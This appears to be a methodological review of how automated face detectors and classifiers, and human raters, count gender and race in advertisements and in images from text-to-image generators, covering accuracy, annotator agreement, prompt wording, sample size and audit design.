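Settings can matter as much as the choice of tool. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), which relies mainly on synthetic faces, one system failed on 22 percent of the images with its default minimum face size and on 3.3 percent with a lower minimum. Most of the failures involved small faces in simulated security footage. A researcher who keeps the default may miss people in the background of advertisements without noticing.

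### Race labels

Race is harder to label than gender, even for a classifier trained on a balanced set of faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace collection because the faces in most existing collections were overwhelmingly White. They ran a face detector over a large public archive of Flickr photographs, had people label 7,125 random faces, and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many pictures they drew from each country and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

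Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label if at least two workers chose it. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those three also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and checked by hand the faces it labelled differently from the workers. This left 108,501 faces in seven groups of roughly equal size.

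A classifier trained on this collection labelled gender correctly for an average of 96 percent of faces, and race for 82 percent, in new pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests. It correctly identified the race of 93 percent of White faces, 82 percent of Black, 74 percent of Middle Eastern, 61 percent of Indian, 38 percent of Southeast Asian and 25 percent of Latino faces. It labelled gender correctly for 97 percent of the same Latino faces, so bad pictures can't explain the low figure for race.

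The tools label gender more accurately than race partly because they choose between two gender categories but seven race categories. A random guess would be right half the time for gender and one time in seven for race. People also tend to signal gender through hair, make-up and clothes, and advertisers have good reason to make it obvious.

The boundaries between racial categories are less clear, and some matter more to a count than others. Recall on Southeast Asian faces rises to 88 percent when they are merged with East Asian ones, which shows that most of the errors were confusions between the two groups. These errors don't affect a count with a single Asian category. The Latino category has a more basic problem, because official statistics often treat it as an ethnicity, which depends on culture, and Latino people can look White, Black or Indigenous. Kärkkäinen and Joo treated it as a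 race that one can judge from the face, but their results suggest that their classifier mostly can't identify it that way.

The FairFace classifier represents each face internally as a list of numbers, so each group of faces has a centre and a spread. Wei and colleagues divided the distance between two groups' centres by the typical spread within the groups. The ratio was between 6 and 7 for any two of White, Black and Asian faces, but below 0.5 for any two of Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so those three groups almost completely overlap.

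Wei and colleagues conclude that these faces are hard to tell apart from looks alone. However, the numbers come from the classifier whose errors they are meant to explain, so they may only restate those errors. The study's 19 human raters provide better evidence because they also confused the three groups with one another, though on generated faces. The researchers therefore merged the three groups into "Others". With four categories, FairFace was 90 percent accurate on the Chicago portraits.

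There is less evidence for the accuracy of Face++'s race labels. Jung and colleagues found them 93 percent accurate, but tested only 100 clear photographs of celebrities (33 White, 33 Black and 34 Asian). With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent. They don't say which seven celebrities Face++ mislabeled. If all seven were Black, recall for Black faces would be only 79 percent. An and Kwak found that Black people made up 8.9 percent of the faces on brands' Instagram accounts. That finding depends on Face++'s recall for Black faces, which the celebrity test does little to establish.

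### Old advertisements and drawn faces

Most of these tools were trained on modern photographs, which look different from older print. Wevers and Smits (2020), in *Detecting Faces, Visual Medium Types, and Gender in Historical Advertisements, 1950-1995*, adapted existing software to scanned advertisements and found that it could detect both faces and gender with high accuracy. Gender was still hard to detect when the image of the face was poor, or when the face was unusually small or large.

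A count that covers several decades can show a misleading trend, even when it uses a single tool, if the pictures change. In an archive like *Vogue*'s, sharper printing could raise the number of faces the software finds and labels correctly, even if the magazine kept hiring the same mix of models. A researcher can test for this by having people label a sample from each decade.

The tools make more errors on drawings than on old photographs. About 80 percent of the pictures in children's books are illustrations, according to *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books* (Szasz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). The researchers marked 5,403 illustrated faces by hand to train a new detector, and trained another on a public set of cartoon faces. Their detectors found 2.5 times as many faces in the test pictures as Google Vision did. If the additional detections were real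 faces, Google Vision found at most about 40 percent of the faces in those pictures.

They also trained a classifier on 980 faces from the books that three people had labelled, and it was 34 percent more accurate on race than FairFace. Some of this advantage may come from learning how the raters settled unclear cases, such as a character drawn with brown skin and few other clues. FairFace wasn't trained on their labels, so it couldn't learn this. Even so, the results are a good reason to count illustrated advertisements separately, or to leave them out, as Stevenson did.

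### How well people agree

Every error rate above is measured against human judgement, which is more reliable for gender than for most other attributes. Jung and colleagues showed each of 1,000 Twitter profile pictures to three online workers, who agreed on gender for 592 and on an age bracket for 165. Many of the other pictures had no face or several, so the 592 can't be read as an agreement rate. If at least 592 pictures showed a single face, the workers agreed on age for at most 28 percent of those.

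The team then tested the gender classifiers on 373 of the unanimous cases, where Face++ was 93 percent accurate. It would probably do worse on people whose gender the workers disagreed about. Moussi and colleagues similarly dropped any picture in which a face was hard to classify. They used only one annotator, so we can't tell from their labels how often a second person would have disagreed.

FairFace's voting rule assigns a race to nearly every face, even when workers disagree. Suppose 40 percent of workers would call a face Latino, 30 percent White and 30 percent Middle Eastern. With two rounds of voting, the face would have a 95 percent chance of staying in the collection. Its official label would be Latino only 45 percent of the time, and a second run of the voting would produce a different label about two times in three. If many Latino faces are like this one, part of the classifier's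 low score comes from labels that people could not reproduce.

A skin tone label depends on the photograph as well as the person, though it seems more objective than an ethnicity label because the viewer does not have to decide what group someone belongs to. Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone partly because of lighting, and their collection includes two pictures of Barack Obama in which his skin tone looks different. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six Fitzpatrick skin types into two groups partly because a rating made from a photograph can easily be off by one type. Merging them makes the labels more reliable but hides any differences among darker-skinned people.

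The test datasets may include almost no people with the darkest skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) applies a classifier that sorts skin into ten tones to several widely used face datasets. FairFace had a reasonable number of faces with medium tones, but none of the datasets had many in the five darkest categories. If that classifier is right, the error rates for Black people in FairFace are based largely on people with medium skin, and the rates for people with the darkest skin could be higher.

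## What changes when the images come from a generator instead of an archive?

An archive of advertisements is a finite record of choices that advertisers have already made, so a researcher with enough computing time can count the faces in all of it. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) treats a generator's output as an infinite population, since a generator can in theory produce an unlimited number of images. A count of generated faces therefore always covers only a sample, and it estimates a probability, such as the chance that the next image will show a woman.

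The probability that a generated face is female depends on the prompt. A model's female share differs between "a nurse" and "a surgeon", so a single figure for the whole model is an average over prompts, and the auditor chooses the prompts and their weights. The list of prompts is therefore the sampling frame, the list from which a researcher draws the sample. The search terms behind the Hussain corpus also affected the result, but they could only select among advertisements that already existed. The most natural weights would be how often people use each prompt, but usually only the companies running the generators have those records.

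### How much the wording matters

Teo and colleagues mainly wanted to correct for classifier errors, but their test images also show how sensitive a generator can be to a prompt's wording. They gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended with different neutral terms. Online workers then labelled about 2,000 of the images by gender. The table compares their percentages of women with those from Balestri's images, which were generated from similar prompts and labelled by DeepFace.

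| Person described as | Stable Diffusion | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6 | 8.0 | 89.8 |
| "one person" | 22.6 | not tested | not tested |
| "a human being" | 26.2 | 0.8 | 86.5 |
| "a person" | 54.8 | 36.2 | 99.0 |
| "someone" | not tested | 72.5 | 99.5 |

Changing "one person" to "a person" in the prompt raised the female share of Stable Diffusion's images from about 23 to 55 percent. People labeled the gender in these images, so classifier error can't explain the jump. Teo and colleagues also compared images made from the same seed, the number that fixes an image's random starting point. In some pairs, the pose and general look stayed the same while the gender changed.

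GPT Image 1.5 is even more sensitive, with a range of 72 points. Gemini's range is only 13 points, partly because its female share is so close to 100 percent that it has little room to vary. On all three models, "a person" produced more women than "an individual" or "a human being" did.

Newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also differ in how much they respond to wording. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on portraits of workers in five hospital jobs. The prompts put "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic", "beautiful" or nothing before the word "portrait", and the researchers generated 100 images for each combination and labelled all 15,000 by hand. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images, the share of paramedics who were men ranged from 21 to 94 percent depending on the wording. On FLUX.1-dev, 5 percent of surgeons were men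 in "beautiful" portraits and 67 percent in "corporate" ones. Qwen-Image barely responded, and showed only male surgeons and only female nurses whatever the adjective. "Beautiful" has obvious gender associations, so these shifts are less surprising than those between near-synonyms, but an auditor could easily add such a word just to get better pictures.

Some studies found that prompt wording made little difference. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports similar results from several templates, including "a photo of X" and "a photo of a person working as X". Wei and colleagues got similar demographics from "sad" and "unhappy". These prompts all named a trait, job or emotion, which may largely determine who appears. Small differences in wording may matter more in a bare prompt like "a person", which specifies less.

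The language of the prompt can also change the demographic mix. When Wei and colleagues asked Kolors, a Chinese model, for a portrait of a person, 46 percent of the faces were female with an English prompt and 0.3 percent with a Chinese one. Three other Chinese models showed no such drop. *BAFIS* (2026) compared English and German prompts and found less gender skew in German for most categories, but a stronger skew toward White faces. Many German job titles are grammatically masculine or feminine, so a translated prompt may no longer be gender-neutral.

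With this much variation, an auditor can find prompts that support very different conclusions about the same model. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) automates this search. It lists prompts that gave equal numbers of men and women, such as one for a cheese maker in a rustic dairy farm, as well as prompts skewed towards a particular group. Such a search can find problems but can't show how common they are. To measure that, the auditor should choose all the prompts before seeing any images.

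### How many images are enough?

A share p estimated from n independent images has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this margin in percentage points for one prompt, and the smallest gap between two prompts that would be statistically significant.

| Images per prompt | Margin near 50% | Margin near 90% | Significant gap between two prompts near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
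| 20 | ±22 | ±13 | 31 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±6 | 14 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 | 4 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many images. If a group never appears in n images, its true share is probably below 3/n. DeepFace labelled none of Balestri's 1,600 Gemini images as Black, so the share with that label under those four prompts is probably below 0.2 percent.

Audits differ widely in how many prompts they use and how many images they generate for each. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, list earlier audits that range from 6 images for each of 1,016 prompts to 10,000 images for each of 40. With six images, the margin of error for a single prompt is 40 percentage points, but the average over a thousand prompts can still be precise. Using many prompts with few images each therefore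 suits claims about occupations in general, but not claims about a single prompt, which require many images from that prompt. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) used 10 images for each of 25 prompts on GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, which was enough to establish a strong male skew among images of one person but not to rank individual prompts.

Small samples can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with five phrasings of each prompt and 20 images per phrasing. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the male share across the five phrasings. It averaged 9.6 points for the oldest model and 13.3 for the newest. With 20 images per phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points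 if the true share were 50 percent, and 9 points if it were 80 percent. Much of the sensitivity they report may therefore be noise, though noise is a less convincing explanation for the increase between the oldest and newest models.

The formula also leaves out the choice of prompts. Gupta and Brown give a margin of 1.8 points for each model's male share across 2,000 images, which covers the randomness of the images but not the choice of the 20 occupations. Suppose the true male share varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the 20 were a random draw from all occupations. The margin for occupations in general would then be about 11 points, and more images of the same 20 jobs would hardly reduce it. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) handles a similar problem in image editing by resampling each input together with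 all its repeated outputs, because treating the repeats as independent would make the margins too narrow. An auditor can likewise resample each prompt together with all the images generated from it.

Pooling prompts or models can hide skews that run in opposite directions. Women made up 61.5 percent of the people across all of Balestri's images, but 93.7 percent in Gemini's and 29.4 percent in GPT Image 1.5's. GPT's figure is also an average of very different results from different prompts. If Balestri had used only "a person" and "someone", 54 percent of the people in GPT's images would have been women, close to an even split, although neither prompt produced one on its own.

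One way around this is to calculate the skew for each prompt and then average the sizes of the skews, ignoring their direction. Gupta and Brown did this by occupation. Between their oldest and newest models, the overall male share fell from 77.0 to 70.1 percent, but the average distance from an even split barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points. The newest model showed more women in jobs such as teaching and social work, but 98 percent of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 percent in the earlier models. The average distance is also biased, because it counts chance deviations in either direction as skew. With 100 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would score about 4 points.

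### Portraits, hidden faces and groups

Auditors often write prompts that make the faces easier to count. Vandewiele and colleagues found that "a surgeon" frequently produced a group, while "a portrait of a surgeon" reliably produced one person. They also asked for realistic photography, because 5 of 100 trial images generated without that instruction were not photorealistic. Mucher and colleagues asked for exactly one person, facing the camera with a neutral expression against a clean background, in the style of a standard ID photo.

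These instructions should reduce missed faces and labelling errors. However, the count then describes ID photos, and few people ask a generator for those. Someone making an advertisement might ask for a family at a barbecue, and that scene could have a different demographic mix. The instructions could also shift the demographics directly, as "corporate" did for surgeons on FLUX.1-dev. An auditor can check by running some of the prompts with and without the ID-photo wording and having people label both sets of images.

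Some images will still have no detectable face. Wei and colleagues discarded these and generated replacements until they had 1,000 faces for each model and emotion. They rejected at most 1.8 percent of images when the prompt named no emotion. They rejected the most images when the prompt said "fearful", for which several models often generated people covering their faces with both hands. That rate was 29.1 percent for Wan2.1 and 20.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but close to zero for Proteus and Kolors.

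Replacing the rejected images restores the sample size, but the gender of the people in them remains unknown. If women make up half of the faces that remain after a 29.1 percent loss, their share of all the generated people could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, depending on how many of the people with hidden faces were women. That range is far wider than the 3-point margin of error for 1,000 images. With a 1.8 percent loss, it is only 49 to 51 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but the loss could still distort a comparison between emotions if women and men cover their faces at different rates. People could probably label many of the rejected images from hair and clothing, which would narrow the range with little effort.

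Vandewiele and colleagues replaced 68 of their 15,000 images, mostly because they showed two people or nobody. Gupta and Brown avoided discarding any by using a DeepFace setting that analyses the whole picture when the software finds no face. They write that faces were detected in all 8,100 of their images, but with this setting DeepFace returns a gender whether or not it finds a face. An image with a missed face therefore stays in the count and may be labelled wrongly.

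When images show several people, researchers must also choose which faces to count. Balestri counted only the largest face in each image, whereas the advertising studies usually counted every face. Suppose 60 of 100 images show a man alone, and the other 40 show a man in front of a woman. Counting only the largest face, or only the single-person images, gives no women. Counting every face gives 40 women out of 140 people, or 29 percent. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and the first would not show that the model tends to put women in the background.

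### The model and the product

Most people use an image model through a product, which may change the prompt before the model receives it. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that a language model adds detail to Imagen 4 prompts by default, although developers can turn this off. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. The ID-photo prompts that Mucher and colleagues gave to Imagen 4 Fast were longer than that. If they used this service with the rewriter on, they would not have seen the text the model received.

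When an image generator rewrites a neutral prompt, it can add demographic attributes that the prompt left out. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the prompts that OpenAI's system wrote for DALL-E 3. These prompts averaged almost four sentences and frequently specified gender, race, ethnicity or age, with words such as "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E favoured women while two Stable Diffusion models favoured men. They noticed OpenAI changing their prompts during the experiment and suggest that this may explain the result. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require images from the same model without the rewriting.

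*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a layer in which GPT-4 checks whether a prompt about a person leaves out race or gender, and fills the gap at random before passing the prompt to Stable Diffusion XL. If the model alone drew men 90 percent of the time, and the layer added "female" to half the prompts, users would see about half women. A count of these images would correctly find balance, but it wouldn't show that the model had no skew, because anyone who used the model without the layer would still get mostly men.

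Image-generation products also withhold some images. OpenAI describes a system for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that refuses some requests, blocks others before generation, and checks finished pictures before the user sees them. In tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. Refusals affect a count in the same way as discarded images, except that there is no picture to inspect. Because of refusals, two generators' totals may also cover different prompts, so a fair comparison should use only the prompts for which both returned images.

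Vandewiele and colleagues tested only open-weight models because companies can hide these steps and change them without notice. With an open model, the auditor controls the prompt and settings, and another team can repeat the test exactly. Open models are therefore better for studying how a model behaves, but testing them can't show what users of a commercial product see. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same measured bias can matter more or less depending on where a system is used. They propose a standard card for each audit that records what the auditors tested, why they chose their measures, and the setting they had in mind. For a face count, the card would need to record whether the images came from the model alone or from a product, and any changes made to the prompt before the images were generated.

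### Repeating the test

In some ways a generator is much easier to study than an archive. If the margin of error is too wide, the auditor can make more images, but the number of pages *Vogue* published in 1975 is fixed. The auditor can also change one word of the prompt and hold everything else constant. Wei and colleagues could measure the effect of an emotion by adding "happy" or "angry" to the same prompt, while Hartmann and colleagues needed a regression to isolate one influence on real advertisements.

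Auditors can also run the same prompts on each new release, as Gupta and Brown did with Stable Diffusion. The overall male share was 77.0 percent for version 1.5, 77.3 percent for version 2.1, 81.0 percent for SDXL and 70.1 percent for version 3 Medium, so it did not fall steadily. But identical settings do not always make a comparison fair. Gupta and Brown generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, while Stability AI designed SDXL for 1,024 by 1,024, and it tends to produce worse pictures at the smaller size. This might have contributed to SDXL's higher male share, and a second run at full size would show whether it did.

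Repeat tests are necessary because commercial models change quickly. Balestri tested the versions available on 28 January 2026. By September, *IMPLICIT-Bench* was testing GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5. A company can withdraw a model at any time, and then nobody can generate new images to check an audit of it. Auditors should therefore save every image, including the rejected ones, with its prompt, settings and date, so that a second team can at least recount the faces.

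## Do automated counts of generated images agree with human counts?

Software and people usually assign the same gender to a generated face. They agree less often on race, especially when the face could pass as Latino, Indian or Middle Eastern. Even when the labels match, the final figures can differ because software and people don't always count the same images. An auditor therefore has to check which images each counted as well as how they were labeled.

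### Six thousand images and seven tools

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested how closely seven automated tools reproduce a human count of gender. They wrote 100 prompts that don't specify gender, each beginning "a photo of one real person" and ending with a job, a personality trait, an activity, an object or a place. They generated 20 images per prompt with each of three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two annotators independently labelled all 6,000 images (Cohen's kappa 0.86), then discussed their disagreements.

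The annotators could not assign a gender to 12.48 percent of the images (18.3 percent for SDXL, 12.0 percent for Dreamlike and 7.2 percent for SD3). Some showed nobody, some showed a person from behind or with a blurred face, and some showed several people. Images of several people were a problem only because the study allowed one label per image, whereas a face count would tally each person. The annotators also excluded images they still disagreed on after discussion. That is reasonable, but it removes the hardest faces from the test and probably makes the tools look slightly better than they are.

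To compare the tools with the annotators, the researchers calculated a bias score for each model:

bias score = average over all prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

A prompt scores 0.5 whether it produces 15 men and 5 women or the reverse. A model that generates only one gender for each prompt scores 1, even if half the prompts produce men and the other half women. SDXL scored 0.752, SD3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631, based on the human labels.

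Three of the seven tools are versions of CLIP, a model trained to score how well a text describes an image. The plain version compares each image with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and picks the better match. The second version discards images in which a face detector finds no face, then those for which CLIP's confidence is below 90 percent. The third can exclude an image as showing an object or a person of uncertain gender. BLIP-2 answers a written question about the image. Face++ and FairFace detect a face and classify it, and MiVOLO crops the image to the person first.

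The table shows how each tool handled the images that the annotators could label ("clear") and those they could not. The last column gives the error in the bias score for SDXL, SD3 and Dreamlike, as a percentage of the human score. The last row covers a tool that Lyu and colleagues built afterwards.

| Tool | Clear images kept | Unlabellable images removed | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Error in bias score |
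|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 90% | 97% | −8.8 / −4.0 / −4.9 |
| CLIP, 90% confidence | 19% | 98% | 94% | 100% | +9.0 / +8.8 / +27.0 |
| CLIP, "uncertain" option | 66% | 45% | 37% | 96% | +8.1 / +4.7 / +13.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 64% | 38% | 88% | 99% | +5.9 / +3.4 / +4.9 |
| Face++ | 98% | 71% | 77% | 98% | +2.1 / none / −5.9 |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 15% | 81% | 99% | +0.9 / −1.9 / −2.9 |
| FairFace | 98% | 72% | 88% | 99% | +1.5 / −0.5 / −5.5 |
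| CLIP-Enhance | 98% | 83% | 92% | 99% | +0.5 / −1.2 / −0.5 |

Plain CLIP labelled 95 percent of the clear images correctly. But it also assigned a gender to every unlabellable image, including those with nobody in them, and it understated the bias of all three models. The extra labels may explain part of that understatement, since any label for the less common gender would have made a prompt's results look more balanced.

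The version with the confidence filter made the largest error. It overstated Dreamlike's score by 26.95 percent, giving about 0.80 instead of 0.63. As a result, it ranked Dreamlike as more biased than SD3, although Dreamlike was the least biased of the three according to the human labels. Yet 98 percent of the labels it kept were correct, which matches the 98 percent agreement with people that an earlier study reported for this method. That figure excludes the 80.9 percent of clear images that the filter discarded.

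Lyu and colleagues attribute the error to the discarded images but don't explain why losing them would raise the score. One likely reason is chance, which inflates this score just as it inflates Gupta and Brown's average distance from an even split. The filter left roughly 1,000 images, or between three and four for each prompt on each model. A prompt that is equally likely to produce a man or a woman scores about 0.18 on average with 20 images and 0.50 with three. A prompt whose true male share is 75 percent should score 0.50, but with three images it averages 0.63, even if every label is right. Prompts that produce only men score 1 whatever the sample size, so chance should inflate the score most for the least one-sided model. Dreamlike was the least one-sided and had by far the largest error. Discarding the same number of images at random and recalculating the scores would show how much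 of the error comes from chance and how much from the kind of face that CLIP is confident about.

### Why a face detector helped

Adding a face detector is not enough by itself, since the method with the worst error already included one. A detector helps when it is the only thing that determines which images are dropped. Face++ and FairFace can classify only the faces they find, and this requirement removed more than 70 percent of the unlabellable images and about 2 percent of the clear ones. Jung and colleagues found that detectors missed far more faces in ordinary photographs of celebrities, but a prompt for "one real person" usually produces a picture in which the face is easier to detect.

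CLIP-Enhance, the tool that Lyu and colleagues built, combines this kind of selection with CLIP's labels. It runs the face detector that comes with FairFace and drops any image in which the second-largest person takes up more than half as much space as the largest. It then crops the image to the main person and uses CLIP to label that person's gender. Its bias scores were within 1.3 percent of the human ones on all three models. However, the researchers tested it on the same 6,000 images whose errors they had studied to design it, so a fresh set would be a fairer test. The rule about a second person also suits a study with one label per image, but not an audit that counts everyone in a group scene.

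Face++ returned no predictions for SD3's images, and Lyu and colleagues don't say why. An auditor who relied on Face++ would have had no figure for one of the three models.

### A correct score from wrong labels

A tool's bias score can be close to the human score even when the tool mislabels many people. The version of CLIP with the "uncertain" option labelled only 37 percent of women correctly, yet its score for SD3 was off by less than 5 percent. MiVOLO came closer to the human score than any other existing tool on SDXL and Dreamlike, although it labelled 19 percent of women as men.

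This happens because the score does not distinguish a skew toward men from a skew toward women. Every tool in the study labelled men more accurately than women, so most errors were women labelled as men. Such errors raise the score of a prompt that mostly produces men and lower the score of one that mostly produces women, so they partly cancel in the average over 100 prompts. Consistent with this explanation, Face++, MiVOLO and FairFace all overstated the bias of SDXL, which drew few women, and understated the bias of Dreamlike, which drew many.

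Comparing the tools prompt by prompt gives a better idea of their accuracy. Lyu and colleagues did this with a second, signed score that runs from −1 for all women to +1 for all men. Halving the average difference between the automated and human scores gives the average error in male share. That error was 3 to 5 percentage points per prompt for FairFace, depending on the image model, and 4 to 10 for MiVOLO. FairFace is therefore the safer choice for a claim such as "this model draws 80 percent of its lawyers as men", even though MiVOLO did better on the overall score for two of the three models.

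The two versions of CLIP, which labelled 90 and 37 percent of women correctly, use the same underlying model. They differ mainly in the text of the labels, which changed from "a photo of a female" to longer descriptions of what a person looks like, and in the addition of an option for uncertain gender. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with using CLIP to count people with glasses. CLIP tended to match them to the general description "a photo of a person" and so undercounted them, and the researchers switched to a model that answers questions about the image. An auditor who uses CLIP should therefore test the wording of the labels as well as the prompts.

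### How well people agree with each other

The evaluation of *EquiSteer*, a method for making a generator's output more balanced, measured how well human annotators agreed with each other. Two annotators labelled 600 images of people in eight occupations, 200 each for gender, race and glasses. The images came from two generators, half of them made with the method and half without, and the annotators did not know which were which. Their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.98 for gender but only 0.71 to 0.73 for race, where they chose among White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino.

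The kappa of 0.98 for gender is much higher than the 0.86 in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Their annotators also had to decide whether an image was clear enough to label, and whose gender to record when it showed several people. Perhaps most of their disagreements were about these decisions. If so, people rarely disagree about the apparent gender of a face they can see.

Gaintseva and colleagues then compared the human labels with those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. On race, the two people disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with GPT-4o. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to relabel a larger set, the images from their experiments, and compared the results with CLIP's. CLIP had failed to recognise many faces from some racial groups, so its labels understated how much the method had improved the racial balance.

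Mucher and colleagues also used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label race in their ID-style portraits. To check its labels, two team members labelled a random sample of 300 images. Their kappa was 0.786 with each other and averaged 0.715 with Gemini. Gemini probably agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other, but chance may account for some of the difference, because each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 with 300 images.

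Agreement was much worse for Hispanic faces, at only 0.463 among the two people and Gemini on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two labellers. In 59 percent of these disagreements the competing label was White, and in 33 percent it was Asian. Gemini tended to label some faces Hispanic that the two people called White, so it probably overcounts Hispanic faces and undercounts White ones. The two people also disagreed considerably with each other about which faces were Hispanic. A better model would therefore not solve the problem, because nobody could show that its labels were right.

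The 19 raters in the study by Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with a wider set of groups. Each rater saw 300 faces from eight generators, 50 for each of six racial groups named in the prompts, and gave a first impression of the person's race. They spent about three seconds on each face. Their answers matched the prompt for 97 percent of Black faces, 96 percent of Asian faces and 89 percent of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and were almost equally likely to label a Latino face as Latino or Middle Eastern.

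The researchers merged these three groups into "Others", which makes the count more reliable. But an audit with this category can't detect that a generator never draws Indian people if it draws enough Latino people. The researchers recruited raters by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, so the raters may also have been more alike than a random sample of the public. Where people draw the line between White and Latino probably depends on where they live, so a panel in another country might have confused the groups differently.

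### Faces generated to order

Human labelling is slow, so several studies generate images from prompts that name a gender and race, then treat those words as the correct labels. This produces thousands of labelled faces in a day, with as many from each group as the researcher wants.

Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on faces generated from prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", using 4,000 faces for each of six emotions. FairFace's label matched the requested gender for at least 97 percent of women and nearly all men. It labelled no more than 2 percent of Asian faces as White. Of the faces requested as White, it labelled only 70 percent as White when the prompt said "happy", 72 percent for "angry" and 80 percent for "disgusted".

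The low White recall matters because the study's main finding is that negative emotions make generated faces more White and happiness makes them less so. The researchers argue that FairFace could not have produced this pattern, since its White recall was lower for happy faces than for angry or disgusted ones. This seems to be the wrong way round. If FairFace misses more White people among the happy faces, its counts will make those faces seem less White than they are, which is what the study found. Suppose 80 percent of the faces were White whatever the emotion. FairFace would correctly label 56 percent of the happy faces as White, compared with 64 percent of the disgusted ones. Some of the shifts in the study may well be larger than this, but the error is in the same direction.

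*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* applied the shortcut to groups. It prompted two generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for two, three or four people of the same gender and race, as in "a group of three Black women". It kept only the images in which a face detector found exactly the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 faces for testing three classifiers.

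| | Race correct | No usable race label | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

The middle column covers faces that a classifier assigned to a group other than the four in the test (White, Black, Asian and Indian), such as Latino. CLIP could not do this because the researchers gave it only the four labels. If the accuracy figures count these faces as errors, DeepFace put about 5 percent of the faces in the wrong one of the four groups, the same as CLIP, while FairFace misplaced under 2 percent. DeepFace's main weakness would then be its use of the extra categories, which an auditor could partly fix by taking the most likely of the four labels instead.

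These percentages do not cover missed faces. When the detector missed someone, the image usually had the wrong number of detected faces, so the researchers had already removed it.

### Unhappy women

Doh and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most added a trait such as "happy", "unintelligent" or "attractive". DeepFace and FairFace labelled nearly all the men correctly whatever the trait, but their accuracy for women varied widely with the trait. The table shows the share of women that each classifier labelled as women.

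| | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no trait | 51.1% | 96.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "unhappy" | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no trait | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, "unhappy" | 9.7% | at least 88.7% |

A third classifier, InsightFace, did almost as badly as DeepFace on unhappy women. It recognised 28.5 percent of those generated by the older model and 12.3 percent of those generated by the newer one. It recognised 1 percent of the unhappy Black women generated by the newer model.

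The generator probably mostly produced pictures of women when prompted for an "unhappy woman". FairFace labelled 91.3 percent of the older model's faces for this prompt as women, while DeepFace labelled 11.3 percent as women, so the two classifiers disagreed on at least 80 percent of the faces. Doh and colleagues did not have people label the faces, so DeepFace may have been right about some of them. But a face is most likely a woman's if the prompt asked for a woman and FairFace, the more accurate classifier, also labelled it as one.

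Many audits use DeepFace, but its test results cast doubt on some trends. Gupta and Brown used it when they found that the male share fell by about 7 points between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and version 3 Medium. In the test by Doh and colleagues, DeepFace recognised half of the women from version 2.1 as women, but three-quarters of those from version 3.5 Medium. If 45 percent of the people were women in both versions, DeepFace would report 77 percent men for the older one and 66 percent for the newer one. The two studies used different versions and prompts, so this doesn't prove that the decline is an artefact. Still, if DeepFace recognises women more reliably in newer images, the reported male share could fall by this much without any change in the actual share.

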